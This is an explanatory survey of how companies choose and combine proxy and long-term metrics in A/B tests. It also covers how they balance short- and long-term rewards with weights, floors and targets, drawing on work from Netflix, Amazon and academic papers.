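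The researchers then built proxies as weighted averages of several metrics. For each narrow band of sensitivity, they searched for the weights that gave the highest alignment. The results form a Pareto frontier of metrics instead of policies, and someone still has to pick a point on it. They tested the proxy they picked on more than 500 later experiments, where it was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early north star. Among experiments in which the later north star moved significantly, the proxy also moved significantly in 72% and the early north star in 40%. The proxy and the later north star never moved significantly in opposite directions, and in the researchers' other analyses this happened in less than 1% of experiments. But "later" meant the last week of a thirty-day test, and the count of opposite movements leaves out any harm too small to move an insensitive north star significantly.

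Sensitivity and alignment can also go into a single number. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the north star's true effect:

quality = (correlation of the true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects).

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because a metric's quality is its alignment divided by a term that grows with noise. Suppose metric A has an alignment of 0.9 but nine times as much noise variance as true variance, while metric B has an alignment of 0.5 and equal amounts of each. A's quality is 0.9/√10 = 0.28 and B's is 0.5/√2 = 0.35, so B is the better guide. With a hundred times as many users, the noise variances fall a hundredfold, and A becomes the better guide, with a quality of 0.86 against B's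 0.50.

Tripuraneni and colleagues used this on 307 tests of a recommendation engine, combining three metrics with weights that depended on each test's size. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single metric. Even 0.302 is modest, because if effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the north star's true effect in about 60% of tests. Decisions should go better than 60% suggests, because many true effects are so close to zero that their sign hardly matters, and companies usually act only on clear results.

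### Blending the two metrics

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, treats the case where the same experiment measures both. The rule combines the estimated effect on the proxy, P̂, with the estimated effect on the north star, Ŷ:

Z = aP̂ + (1 − a)Ŷ,

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The company launches the change if Z exceeds z standard errors, where z is the critical value (1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level). Chou chooses a to maximise

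E[Y × 1{Z > z × standard error of Z}],

where Y is the true effect on the north star and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the expected gain on the north star from launched changes. A change that the company rejects contributes nothing, and a launched change with a negative Y counts as a loss.

The exact solution requires a numerical search, but in large enough experiments the best weights are very nearly proportional to

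(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Here n is the number of users in each arm. The matrix Σ holds the variances of the true effects across experiments, σ_P² and σ_Y², and their covariance σ_PY. Ω holds the variances of the two metrics across individual users, ω_P and ω_Y, and their covariance ω_PY. Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effects with those of the north star, so it consists of σ_PY and σ_Y². The factor 2/n is there because an estimated effect is the difference between two averages over n users. With two metrics, we can write k for 2(1 + z²)/n and multiply out:

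- proxy: k(ω_Y σ_PY − ω_PY σ_Y²)
- north star: σ_P² σ_Y² − σ_PY² + k(ω_P σ_Y² − ω_PY σ_PY)

Dividing each by their sum gives the weights. As n grows, k goes to zero, and so does the proxy's weight.

Chou's simulation sets the variance of true effects at 1.0 for the proxy and 0.01 for the north star, with a covariance of 0.08 (a correlation of 0.8). The variance across users is 25 for the proxy and 16 for the north star, with a covariance of 8. With these values, the proxy's expression becomes 1.2k and the north star's becomes 0.0036 − 0.39k. At 1,000 users per arm, k is 0.0074 and the proxy gets 93% of the weight. At 20,000, k is 0.00037 and the proxy gets 11%. Below about 800 users per arm, the north star's expression is negative, so the rule uses the proxy alone.

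Although its weight is only 11% at 20,000 users, the proxy still has slightly more influence on the blend than the north star, because its true effects spread ten times as widely. A typical proxy effect of 1 adds 0.114 to the blend, while a typical north star effect of 0.1 adds 0.089.

Suppose a test shows the proxy up by 1 and the north star down by 0.1. With 1,000 users per arm, the fall in the north star is only about half a standard error, which is weak evidence of harm. Z is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.35, so the company launches. With 20,000 users per arm, the same fall is 2.5 standard errors. Z is 0.025, below the threshold of 0.063, so the company doesn't launch.

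The table gives each rule's expected gain with these parameters as a share of what a company would gain if it knew every true effect. The gains are calculated with Chou's formula.

| Users per arm | Weight on proxy | North star only | Proxy only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 17% | 73% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 46% | 79% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 77% | 80% | 87% |

Blending adds almost nothing in small tests, where the proxy provides nearly all the usable information. It helps more in larger tests, because a rule that uses only the proxy can never get above 80%, the correlation between the true effects.

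The critical value, z, also affects the weights. It multiplies the noise by 1 + z², or 3.7 at the usual 5% level, which shifts weight towards the more precise metric. If the company launched whenever the blend was positive (z = 0), the proxy's weight at 1,000 users would be 46% instead of 93%, and the gain would rise from 73% to 79%. In this model z = 0 is the best threshold, because the company then launches every change that is more likely to help the north star than to harm it. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with effects estimated from a real programme of experiments, where the p-value threshold that maximised returns was nearer 0.5 than 0.05. Neither calculation includes the cost of launching a useless change, so a company that has to maintain every feature it launches has a reason to set a stricter threshold.

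### False launches that increase with the size of the test

Larger experiments normally make decisions safer, but under a proxy-only rule they raise the risk of launching changes that do nothing for the north star. With a correlation of 0.8, changes with exactly zero effect on the north star still have true effects on the proxy, which vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. Some of these changes raise the proxy, and a larger test is more likely to detect the increase. With Chou's parameters, the proxy-only rule launches 28% of these zero-effect changes at 1,000 users per arm and 45% at 20,000, and the share approaches 50% as tests grow. If the proxy were perfectly aligned, these changes would not affect it either, and the rate would stay at 5%.

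Testing on more users reduces chance error but doesn't correct a misaligned proxy. Even with unlimited users, about 20% of the changes that a proxy-only rule launches would lower the north star. The blend launches 28% of the zero-effect changes at 1,000 users and 21% at 20,000, and this share falls towards 5% as the north star's weight in the blend grows. A rule that uses only the north star launches 5% of the zero-effect changes at any test size, but it misses most of the good changes when tests are small.

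### Clicks and plays at Netflix

Chou applied the method to a Netflix programme with 15 tests and 50 treatment arms. The north star was "plays", and the proxy was "clicks", an earlier step that is less closely tied to long-term engagement. Clicks moved significantly in about 60% of arms and plays in about 25%.

At the median size of about 5 million users per arm, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. It put all the weight on clicks below about 2 million users per arm, and about 90% on plays at 25 million. The blend had the highest expected gain at every size in the data. Clicks alone also beat plays alone at every size, though by less in larger tests.

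These gains are calculated from the fitted model, not measured from launches Netflix made under the rule. The effects on clicks and plays were strongly linearly related across the 50 arms, so the programme contained few serious conflicts. It gives good evidence about how to weigh a noisy north-star metric, but little about how well the rule handles clickbait.

### When the assumptions fail

Chou assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied experiments at Microsoft's Bing and found extremely fat tails, meaning that rare changes had far larger effects than a bell curve would predict. Chou repeated the simulations with a moderately fat-tailed distribution, and the blend still did better than either metric alone. But Chou tested only one such distribution, and in it the proxy and the north star were as well aligned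 for extreme changes as for ordinary ones.

The model also assumes that true effects average zero. Tripuraneni and colleagues checked this in their archive and found that each metric's average effect was at most a tenth of its standard deviation. The assumption can fail elsewhere, for example in a team that has run out of good ideas. Suppose that changes lower the north star by 0.05 on average, and that a test with 1,000 users per arm shows the proxy up by 0.5 and the north star flat. The blend is 2.2 standard errors above zero, so the company launches. But the best estimate of the true effect on the north star is −0.012, whereas it would be +0.034 if effects averaged zero.

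The most fragile assumption is that new changes resemble old ones. Suppose Chou's weights come from an archive with a correlation of 0.8, and the team then starts using clickbait, so that the correlation among new changes is −0.5. At 1,000 users per arm, the old weights produce a loss equal to 45% of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring. At 20,000, they still produce 24% of that gain, because most of the weight is then on the north star. Large tests therefore give some protection against a proxy that has become misleading.

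Chou's analysis of test sizes supports the opposite conclusion. For ordinary critical values, the gain per user falls as a test grows, so a company with spare users gains more by starting another test than by enlarging those it has. With the simulation's parameters, twenty tests of 1,000 users per arm have about 17 times the expected gain of one test of 20,000. This assumes the company has twenty ideas of equal quality, and in tests that small, decisions depend almost entirely on the proxy. Chou recommends running more, smaller tests only when the proxy is good, but a company that runs only small tests will be slow to notice if its proxy gets worse.

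Even in a stable programme, the weights are only as accurate as the estimate of alignment. At 5,000 users per arm, the proxy's weight is 13% if the correlation is 0.5, 37% if it is 0.8 and 63% if it is 0.9. An archive may not contain enough information to distinguish these correlations. Provenzano calculates that, for a typical metric, the 262 experiments at Zalando carried about as much information as ten equally influential ones, because a few experiments with unusually large effects dominated the fits. Netflix's programme had 15 tests.

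A company can avoid some of these assumptions by scoring whole decision rules on past tests. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, did this with 123 Netflix tests, using some of each test's users to pick the winner and the rest to measure its effect on the north star. One rule launched the arm with the largest gain on a new proxy if either the old or the new proxy was significant. It would have improved the north star by an estimated 33% more than the existing rule did. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Netflix adopted the rule. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it does assume that launching one change doesn't alter the effects of others, and it too relies on future tests resembling past ones.

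### A north star measured too early

The blending rule is meant to maximise the north star's true effect during the test. If that effect later changes sign, the rule cannot correct for it, and larger tests make this worse by shifting weight to the misleading number. Sigerson and colleagues note that retention is hard to measure in a test of ordinary length when users decide whether to renew at fixed intervals, such as every 30 days. In a two-week test of a monthly service, only about half of the subscribers face a renewal decision, and by then they have seen the new version for only a few days on average.

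Suppose the true effects on renewal during the test and a year later have a correlation of 0.8. With unlimited users, the blend would launch whatever raises early renewal, and about a fifth of its launches would lower renewal a year later. The arithmetic is the same as for the proxy-only rule, because early renewal is itself a proxy for renewal a year later.

The formula can be adapted by letting Γ hold each metric's covariance with the effect a year later. The weights then no longer converge on the early north star, and a well-chosen medium-term metric can keep some of the weight no matter how large the test is. Estimating that covariance requires past experiments that ran for a year, which are scarce and which the surrogate index also needs.

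### When both metrics matter

Chou's weights reflect how informative each metric is about a single goal. Sometimes a company cares about both metrics for their own sake, and then past experiments can't supply the weights. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a method for such cases in Amazon's supply chain, where a policy may raise revenue but require more investment.

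Managers first state their trade-offs, such as $10 of revenue being worth $1 of profit. The method then estimates the change's effects from the new experiment and earlier ones, and recommends launching if the expected loss is lower than that of rolling back. If a change is expected to raise revenue by $100,000 and lower profit by $5,000, the revenue gain is worth $10,000 of profit, so the company launches, provided that launching costs no more than rolling back. A manager who values $25 of revenue at $1 of profit would not launch, because the gain would be worth $4,000 of profit, less than the $5,000 lost.

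## How can a policy be chosen when none is best on both rewards?

A company that knows how much revenue it would trade for a dollar of profit can decide whether to launch a change for everyone. But a change usually helps some people and harms others, so a policy that decides person by person can do better on both rewards than launching for all or for none.

### A rule for each person

Suppose the video service can switch a new ranking on or off for each subscriber. Its subscribers fall into four equal-sized groups. The table shows how the ranking changes each group's clicks per week and renewal rate (in percentage points).

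| Group | Effect on clicks | Effect on renewal | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | +3 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

If the service launched the ranking for everyone, clicks would rise by 0.75 per subscriber and renewal would stay the same.

The score is the effect on clicks plus a weight times the effect on renewal. A weight of 2 means that the service would give up 2 weekly clicks for one point of renewal. Write τ_S(x) and τ_Y(x) for the short-term and long-term effects on people with characteristics x, and w for the weight. Let π(x) be 1 for people the policy treats and 0 for the rest. Compared with treating nobody, the policy is worth

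E[π(X) × (τ_S(X) + wτ_Y(X))].

Each person contributes a separate term, so the best policy treats exactly the people whose score is positive. *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule for any yes-or-no action. If treating someone has a cost, measured in clicks, the score must exceed it.

The service treats group 1 at every weight and never treats group 4. Group 3's score turns positive when the weight passes 0.5, and group 2's score turns negative when the weight passes 1.5, so there are three policies to choose from.

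| Weight on renewal | Groups treated | Average effect on clicks | Average effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 (such as 0) | 1 and 2 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 (such as 1) | 1, 2 and 3 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Above 1.5 (such as 2) | 1 and 3 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

The middle policy beats a launch for everyone on both rewards.

On a graph with clicks on the horizontal axis and renewal on the vertical axis, these policies are the corners of the Pareto frontier. The frontier starts at the lower right, where the service treats groups 1 and 2. It climbs steeply to the left until the service also treats all of group 3, then more gently as the service drops group 2. The service can reach the points between corners by treating part of a group. If it treats groups 1 and 2 and a random half of group 3, clicks rise by 1.125 and renewal stays the same.

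On the steep segment, each additional point of renewal means losing 0.5 clicks, and on the gentle one it means losing 1.5. The chosen policy changes at these two weights, because moving to the next corner is worthwhile only if the service values a point of renewal at more than the clicks lost to gain it.

The frontier has the same shape when actions influence later situations. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it consists of flat pieces whose corners are policies that never randomise. Neighbouring corner policies differ in only one state, so an agent can reach any point on the segment between them by randomising in that state alone. How often it should follow each policy there depends on how often each policy visits the state. If the first policy spends 20% of its time there and the second 10%,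 the agent has to follow the first on two-thirds of its visits to reach the midpoint of the segment. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that under any fixed rule the process settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

### Estimating both values when late outcomes are missing

The service does not know these effects and has to estimate them from its records, where many renewals are missing. In the setting that Wu and colleagues study, each person has recorded characteristics X, an action A (1 for people who got the change), an early outcome S and, for some people only, a late outcome Y. The method needs two assumptions:

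1. As with the surrogate index, nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcomes. People of every type also had some chance of getting the change and some chance of not getting it.
2. Among people with the same characteristics, action and early outcome, those whose late outcome is missing would on average have fared like the rest, and everyone had some chance of having their late outcome recorded.

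The second assumption still holds if people with a bad first week drop out of the records more often, because the early outcome accounts for that. It fails if people who cancel also delete their accounts, because whether the late outcome is recorded then depends on the outcome itself.

The method fits separate forecasts for people with and without the change, so it needs some late outcomes from both groups. Unlike the surrogate index, it does not assume that the change affects the late outcome only through the early one.

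The service first estimates four things from its records: each person's chance of getting the change, e(X); the chance that their late outcome is on record, r(X, S); a forecast of the late outcome from characteristics alone, m(X); and a forecast that also uses the early outcome, m̃(X, S). The last three are specific to people with or without the change. For someone whom the policy would treat, the estimated late outcome is

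m(X) + [A / e(X)] × [m̃(X, S) − m(X)] + [A × R / (e(X) × r(X, S))] × [Y − m̃(X, S)],

where R is 1 if the late outcome is on record and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a subscriber's characteristics predict a 0.60 probability of renewal under the new ranking, and half of similar subscribers got that ranking. If she did not get it, her estimate is 0.60. If she got it and a good first week raised the forecast to 0.70, her estimate is 0.60 + 0.10/0.5 = 0.80. The 0.10 increase is divided by 0.5 because she also stands in for a similar person who did not get the ranking. If the service has renewal records for a quarter of people like her, including her, the estimate then rises by 0.30/(0.5 × 0.25) = 2.4 if she renewed and falls by 0.70/(0.5 × 0.25) = 5.6 if she cancelled. Estimates for individuals can therefore be below 0 or above 1, but the errors cancel in the average over many people.

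The average is correct as long as either e or m is right and either r or m̃ is right, even if the other two estimates are wrong. The service fits the forecasts on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that they don't fit noise in the data they are meant to correct. It then searches for the policy with the highest estimated weighted sum. For policies with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, the loss from using estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so having four times as many people halves it.

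Early outcomes help most where many late outcomes are missing. In the example, suppose the probability of renewal is 0.90 after a good first week and 0.30 after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If a quarter of renewal outcomes are recorded, using the first week reduces the variance of the estimate by 28%, as much as having about 39% more subscribers would. If all of them were recorded, using the first week would not reduce the variance.

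### What the tests found

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three commonly used datasets. IHDP covers 747 children, of whom 139 received high-quality home visits intended to improve their later cognitive scores. JOBS covers 2,570 people, of whom 237 received job training. PRODUCT records how 1,411 users of a short-video platform watched 3,327 videos. The researchers used formulas to simulate the long-term outcomes in all three. In IHDP and JOBS, they kept the participants' real characteristics but also simulated the short-term outcomes, so the results are not evidence about whether home visits or job training involve such a trade-off.

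In the JOBS data with 10% of late outcomes missing, the learned policies had these total effects, compared with treating nobody.

| What the policy maximised | Short-term total | Long-term total |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term outcome only | +420 | −27 |
| Long-term outcome only | +325 | +96 |
| Both, equally weighted | +396 | +75 |

The policy trained on the short-term outcome did harm in the long run, while weighting the two outcomes equally kept most of the gain on each. On IHDP, the equally weighted policy scored higher on the long-term outcome than the policy trained on that outcome alone, 1,743 to 1,695. No policy can score higher on the long-term outcome than the one that maximises it, so the difference must come from errors in estimation or training. The complete short-term outcomes may have made training more stable.

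The learned policies were also far from ideal. The equally weighted policy disagreed with the threshold rule for 47% of people on JOBS and 40% on IHDP, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these people may have had effects near zero, in which case the mistakes made little difference to total reward. On JOBS, equal weights beat the long-term outcome alone by 49 points of total reward, but by only 2 points when 30% of late outcomes were missing.

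The simulated gaps in the data violated the method's assumption that everyone's late outcome has some chance of being observed. The researchers ranked people by a score computed from their characteristics and early outcome and hid the late outcomes of those at the top, so the method had to extrapolate from the others.

### Preference vectors

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning the Optimal Policy for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* that weighted sums cannot find policies where the frontier bends inwards, and that they give inferior policies when the rewards are related. Their alternative uses preference vectors, which are arrows pointing in different directions on the graph of short-term and long-term reward. The vector (0.98, 0.17) points almost entirely towards the short-term reward, and (0.50, 0.87) points mostly towards the long-term one. Each vector has its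 own region of the graph, containing the outcomes closer in direction to it than to any other vector.

Within each wedge, the method starts with a random policy and adjusts it until its outcome falls inside the wedge. It then keeps making small changes that improve both rewards without leaving the wedge, until no such change exists. This gives one policy per arrow. But if the problem has inward bends, a policy that no small change can improve may still be worse on both rewards than a very different policy.

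An arrow is hard to interpret, so Yang and colleagues translate it into a floor, the lowest acceptable value of one reward while the policy maximises the other. Each arrow determines a pair of weights, the weights determine a threshold rule, and the floor is the average short-term reward under that rule. In the four-group example, a weight of 1 corresponds to a floor of +1.00 on clicks. This translation therefore uses the weighted sum that the method is meant to replace.

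The experiments again used IHDP and JOBS, with simulated outcomes, ten arrows and 50 runs for each. Each policy's score was half its short-term gain plus half its long-term gain.

| | Decomposition method | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| JOBS, average score over ten arrows | 156.6 | 148.9 |
| JOBS, arrows with the higher score | 10 | 0 |
| IHDP, average score over ten arrows | 38.2 | 39.0 |
| IHDP, arrows with the higher score | 7 | 3 |

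The method did clearly better on JOBS. Its short-term reward there also varied less between runs (a variance of about 58 against 77), while the long-term reward varied about equally for both methods. On IHDP it did better for most arrows but had a slightly lower average, and a weighted sum had the highest single score (43.6).

These results don't show that weighted sums miss part of the frontier. The score is itself a weighted sum, so no method could score higher than an exact search with equal weights. On JOBS, the weighted sum that counted only the short-term reward reached 1,612 on that reward, while the decomposition method reached 1,618 with an arrow that also counted the long-term reward. As with the IHDP result of Wu and colleagues, this can happen only if training or estimation is inexact. The decomposition method may well be easier to train, which would be a good reason to use it,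 but not the one its inventors emphasise.

The calculated floors also need caution. On IHDP, where the short-term outcome is a yes or no, the floor falls from a success rate of 0.82 for someone who cares only about the short term to 0.52 for someone who cares only about the long term. On JOBS the floors range from 0.70 to 0.88, but the learned policies achieved only about 0.63, probably because the formula adds up the estimated gains of people the rule selects for their large estimated gains, and such estimates tend to be too high.

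### Do weights miss part of the frontier?

A weighted sum works even when the rewards are related. In the four-group example, the two effects have a correlation of −0.44, and varying the weights still produced every corner. If both weights are positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum cannot be dominated, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum.

Whether the frontier bends inward depends on which policies the service may use. Suppose it applies one policy to a random 30% of subscribers and another to the rest. Its average on each reward is then 30% of the first policy's value plus 70% of the second's, so its pair of averages lies on the straight line between the two policies' pairs of values. If the service may randomise freely, it can reach every point on every such line, so the set of achievable values is convex and its frontier has no inward bends.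 Each point on that frontier has a straight line through it that touches the set without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives a weight for which the point is best.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that in multi-step decision problems with randomised policies, maximising weighted sums of the rewards, with every weight positive, recovers exactly the Pareto frontier. A weight of zero can lead to a dominated policy. In one of the paper's examples, two actions both earn 0.8 on the first reward but 0.2 and 0.7 on the second, so someone who gives the second reward no weight may pick the action that earns 0.2.

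They also show that weights can miss undominated policies when randomising is not allowed. For an example with the four groups, suppose the service can give the new ranking to at most half of its subscribers and must give everyone in a group the same ranking.

| Groups treated | Average effect on clicks | Average effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 only | +0.50 | +0.25 |
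| 1 and 3 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

No weight selects the policy of treating group 1 alone, even though no permitted policy dominates it. Below a weight of 1, the service prefers treating groups 1 and 2, and above 1 it prefers treating groups 1 and 3. Setting a floor of 0.25 points on the increase in renewal does select treating group 1 alone, because that policy gets the most clicks of any permitted policy that meets the floor.

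If the service may split groups, it can treat group 1 and half of each of groups 2 and 3. This uses the same capacity, adds 0.75 clicks and raises renewal by 0.25 points, so it dominates treating group 1 alone. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) likewise excludes from the frontier any action that a mixture of two others dominates, even if neither does so alone.

A company can split a group without randomizing. For example, treating only the subscribers in group 3 with even account numbers has the same average effect as deciding by coin toss. When a policy distinguishes thousands of small groups, each group changes the averages so little that any gaps between corners are tiny. Weighting the rewards is therefore more likely to miss something important when there are few options and everyone must get the same one, as when a company chooses among a handful of finished versions of a product.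 It can also miss policies if the company insists on simple rules, such as a single age cut-off.

The two rewards can conflict even when choosing a dose for a single person. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) study treatments with adjustable doses in *Pareto-Optimal Estimation and Policy Learning on Short-term and Long-term Treatment Effects*. One example is a drug that speeds recovery at a higher dose but causes worse side effects years later. They tested their method on JOBS, using formulas for the dose and both outcomes. Apart from terms that depend only on the person, the short-term outcome for a dose T is 1.7 sin(2T), and the long-term outcome is 0.7T minus the short-term outcome. Doses in their plots run from 5 to 12.

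Suppose we maximise the short-term outcome plus w times the long-term one. As w rises from zero to about 0.74, the best dose rises from 10.2 to 10.5. It then jumps to 12 and falls to 11.9 at very high weights. No weight makes 11 the best dose, although no other single dose dominates it. Giving some patients 10.5 and others 12 would do slightly better on average than giving everyone 11, but a patient who wants the compromise would not get it. The objection to weighted sums therefore holds in this example, although a sine wave is not a realistic dose response.

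The method of Wang and colleagues uses the idea of a Pareto frontier twice, first in training. One neural network must predict both outcomes and remove the influence of whatever determined each person's past dose, and these tasks can conflict. At each step, the method automatically weights the tasks so that none dominates. This reduced prediction errors. On JOBS, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the short-term outcome and 0.19 for the long-term one, compared with 1.00 and 1.04 for the best rival. The gains on IHDP were smaller, with errors of 0.38 against 0.46 for the short-term outcome and 0.18 against 0.24 for the long-term one.

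In the second use, another network picks a dose for each person, and training reduces the gap between each outcome and its best attainable value. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers plotted the results for two randomly chosen people in each of four datasets, and each chosen dose lay on the frontier. They did not compare the method with a weighted sum. Being on the frontier is also a weak test, because the dose that maximises the short-term outcome alone lies there too. The method gives each person one dose, and the decision-maker has no direct way to ask for a different balance.

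### Stating a preference with weights, floors or targets

To set a weight, someone has to decide how many clicks a point of renewal is worth. Few people have this number in mind, and it depends on the units. If the service recorded renewal as a share instead of in percentage points, every weight in the example would be a hundred times larger. The effect of changing the weight is also hard to foresee. Any weight between 0.5 and 1.5 gives the same policy, but raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 cuts the gain in clicks from 1.00 to 0.25.

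A floor on one reward, such as "renewal must not fall", is easier to state than an exchange rate between the two. It also suits medicine, where a treatment may have a side effect that doctors must keep rare. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) addresses this problem by maximising a primary outcome while controlling an adverse event. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* maximises one reward while keeping the other at or above 0.25.

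However, a floor does not show how many clicks the service gives up to meet it. In the four-group example, raising the floor on renewal from 0 to 0.1 points reduces clicks by 0.05, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces them by 0.15. A floor of 0.8 is impossible, because no policy raises renewal by more than 0.75 points. Someone who sets a floor should therefore see the weight it implies, and someone who sets a weight should see both resulting averages. When policies can randomise, the two methods describe the same frontier, so the service can calculate a weight from a floor or a floor from a weight.

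Setting a floor on one reward and weighting the two rewards differ in the middle of a straight segment of the trade-off curve. With a floor of 0.5 points on renewal, the service treats groups 1 and 3 and half of group 2, for a gain of 0.625 clicks. The matching weight is 1.5, but at that weight treating all, none or any part of group 2 scores the same, so the weight alone does not determine the policy. Qiu and colleagues regard this lack of control as the main weakness of weights when policies may randomise.

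They recommend setting a target for each reward instead. The service first finds the best attainable value of each reward, here +1.25 clicks and +0.75 points of renewal. It then minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls from these values. With equal weights, it treats groups 1 and 3 and 80% of group 2, which gives +0.85 clicks and +0.35 points of renewal, each 0.4 short of its best. A small change in the weights now moves the policy slightly along the frontier instead of making it jump. This method can also find undominated policies when randomising is not allowed.

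Luo and Pappas show that the best policy lies on the frontier for any score that improves whenever one reward improves and the other does not get worse. With two rewards, the agent needs to mix at most two deterministic policies. The service can also set its preferences after it collects data. Qiu and colleagues give an algorithm that explores once and can then compute a nearly best policy for any targets, though halving its error takes about four times as much exploration. Rastogi and colleagues learn policies at several timescales, so that plentiful fast feedback helps the system learn from scarce slow feedback.

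All of these methods use estimates, and floors are especially sensitive to estimation errors. If a policy's estimated effect on renewal is exactly at the floor, its true effect has about a 50% chance of being below it, and probably more because the search favours policies with overestimated effects. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 points. To be 95% sure that renewal doesn't fall, the service has to aim for an estimated gain of about 0.16 points, and so gets 0.08 fewer clicks than if it aimed for zero.

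Weights, floors and targets also apply to averages, which can hide one group's losses. At a weight of 1, the service gives the new ranking to group 2, whose renewal rate falls by 2 points, because the gains of groups 1 and 3 make up for the loss. Giving it to group 1 alone would harm nobody on either reward, but this policy lies below the frontier because another policy gets twice as many extra clicks with the same gain in renewal. Someone who refuses to trade one group's losses for another's gains could still reasonably prefer it. If the short-term and long-term effects fall on the same person, as with a drug, the doctor can instead ask each patient how much weight to give the long-term effect and apply the threshold rule to the answer. A patient in group 2 who values the long-term effect half as much as the short-term one should take the drug, and one who values it twice as much should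 not.

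## Does training on the long-term reward remove the problem?

A service whose only goal is renewal could train on renewal directly instead of using weights, floors or targets to balance two rewards. Several companies have done something close to this and measured gains. But late rewards are hard to learn from, and a system that does learn from them may earn more reward by changing its users in ways that a system trained on clicks would not be rewarded for.

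### Why renewals are hard to learn from

Renewals are much scarcer than clicks, and each one follows weeks of separate decisions. Suppose a new policy makes 30 rankings a month for each subscriber and raises the renewal rate from 60% to 61.5%, with every ranking contributing equally. An experiment needs about 17,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the whole effect. Detecting the 0.05 points that a single ranking contributes would take 900 times as many, or about 15 million in each group.

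Old records don't solve this unless the service assumes something about how the rankings combine to affect renewal. Suppose the old system chose at random among ten possible rankings each time, and the service wants to know how often people would have renewed under a policy that always makes one particular choice. To estimate clicks on a single ranking, it can use the tenth of the records that show that choice. But renewal depends on all 30 rankings, so the service needs subscribers who got the policy's choice every time, and the chance of that is 1 in 10³⁰ for each subscriber.

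*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes further difficulties at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Events outside the app affect when people come back. Return visits also differ between weekdays and weekends, and very active users return soon whatever the app shows them. Users take hours or days to return, and by then training has already changed the recommendation policy that led to the visit, which makes learning unstable. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study from the image-sharing site Pinterest, many existing methods therefore rely on clicks and saves instead.

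### Nested policies

Rastogi and colleagues reduce the number of decisions that have to be learned from late rewards. In terms of the video service, their method has four steps:

1. Use the plentiful clicks to learn a family of ranking policies. One way is to train a single policy and then alter it, for example by pushing suspected clickbait down the list with six different strengths. Another is to train on different mixtures of early rewards, such as clicks and likes. In that case one model can take the mixture as an input, so the service doesn't have to train each version separately.
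2. Give each subscriber a randomly chosen member of the family for a whole month. Record who got which version, the probability of that choice, and whether the subscriber renewed.
3. From these records, train a slow policy that chooses a member of the family for each type of subscriber.
4. In use, let the slow policy choose once a month and let the chosen ranking policy make every decision until the next month.

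The slow policy π maximises an estimate of the average late reward,

(1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ] × rᵢ,

where xᵢ describes subscriber i, aᵢ is the version that subscriber received, pᵢ is the probability of that choice, and rᵢ is 1 for a renewal and 0 otherwise. If the service assigned six strengths with equal probability, and the slow policy would give busy subscribers strength 4, then a busy subscriber who received strength 4 and renewed counts as 6. All other busy subscribers count as 0. One record in six is now useful. With more than two timescales, the service repeats the procedure, and each level chooses among policies learned at the level below.

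A bound from learning theory explains why this should need less late data. Before seeing any renewals, the service has some spread of guesses P about which policy is best. Let Q be a narrow spread around the policy that really is best for renewal. With high probability, the error in estimating the value of policies drawn from Q is at most on the order of

√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where KL measures how far Q is from the guesses, δ is the small probability that the bound fails, and n is the number of late observations. Training on clicks moves the guesses. If it moves them closer to the best renewal policy, KL falls, and so does the number of renewals needed for the same accuracy.

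Rastogi and colleagues work out a case with 50 adjustable parameters, of which early feedback settles 49 correctly. With only one parameter left to learn, the system needs 98% fewer late observations. It also needs early observations, 49/50 as many as the late ones it would otherwise have needed. These arrive ten times as often, so they reduce the saving by 9.8 percentage points, to 88.2%. In a case like this, collecting enough late data might take weeks instead of years.

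The saving depends on how much the two goals have in common. If early feedback set only 25 of the 50 parameters correctly, the same arithmetic would give a saving of 45%. If it left the system further from the best renewal policy than an arbitrary starting point would be, the argument would give no saving. The slow policy is also limited to the family it receives, so if all six versions of a service recommend the same worthless series, recording more renewals will not help it find a better policy.

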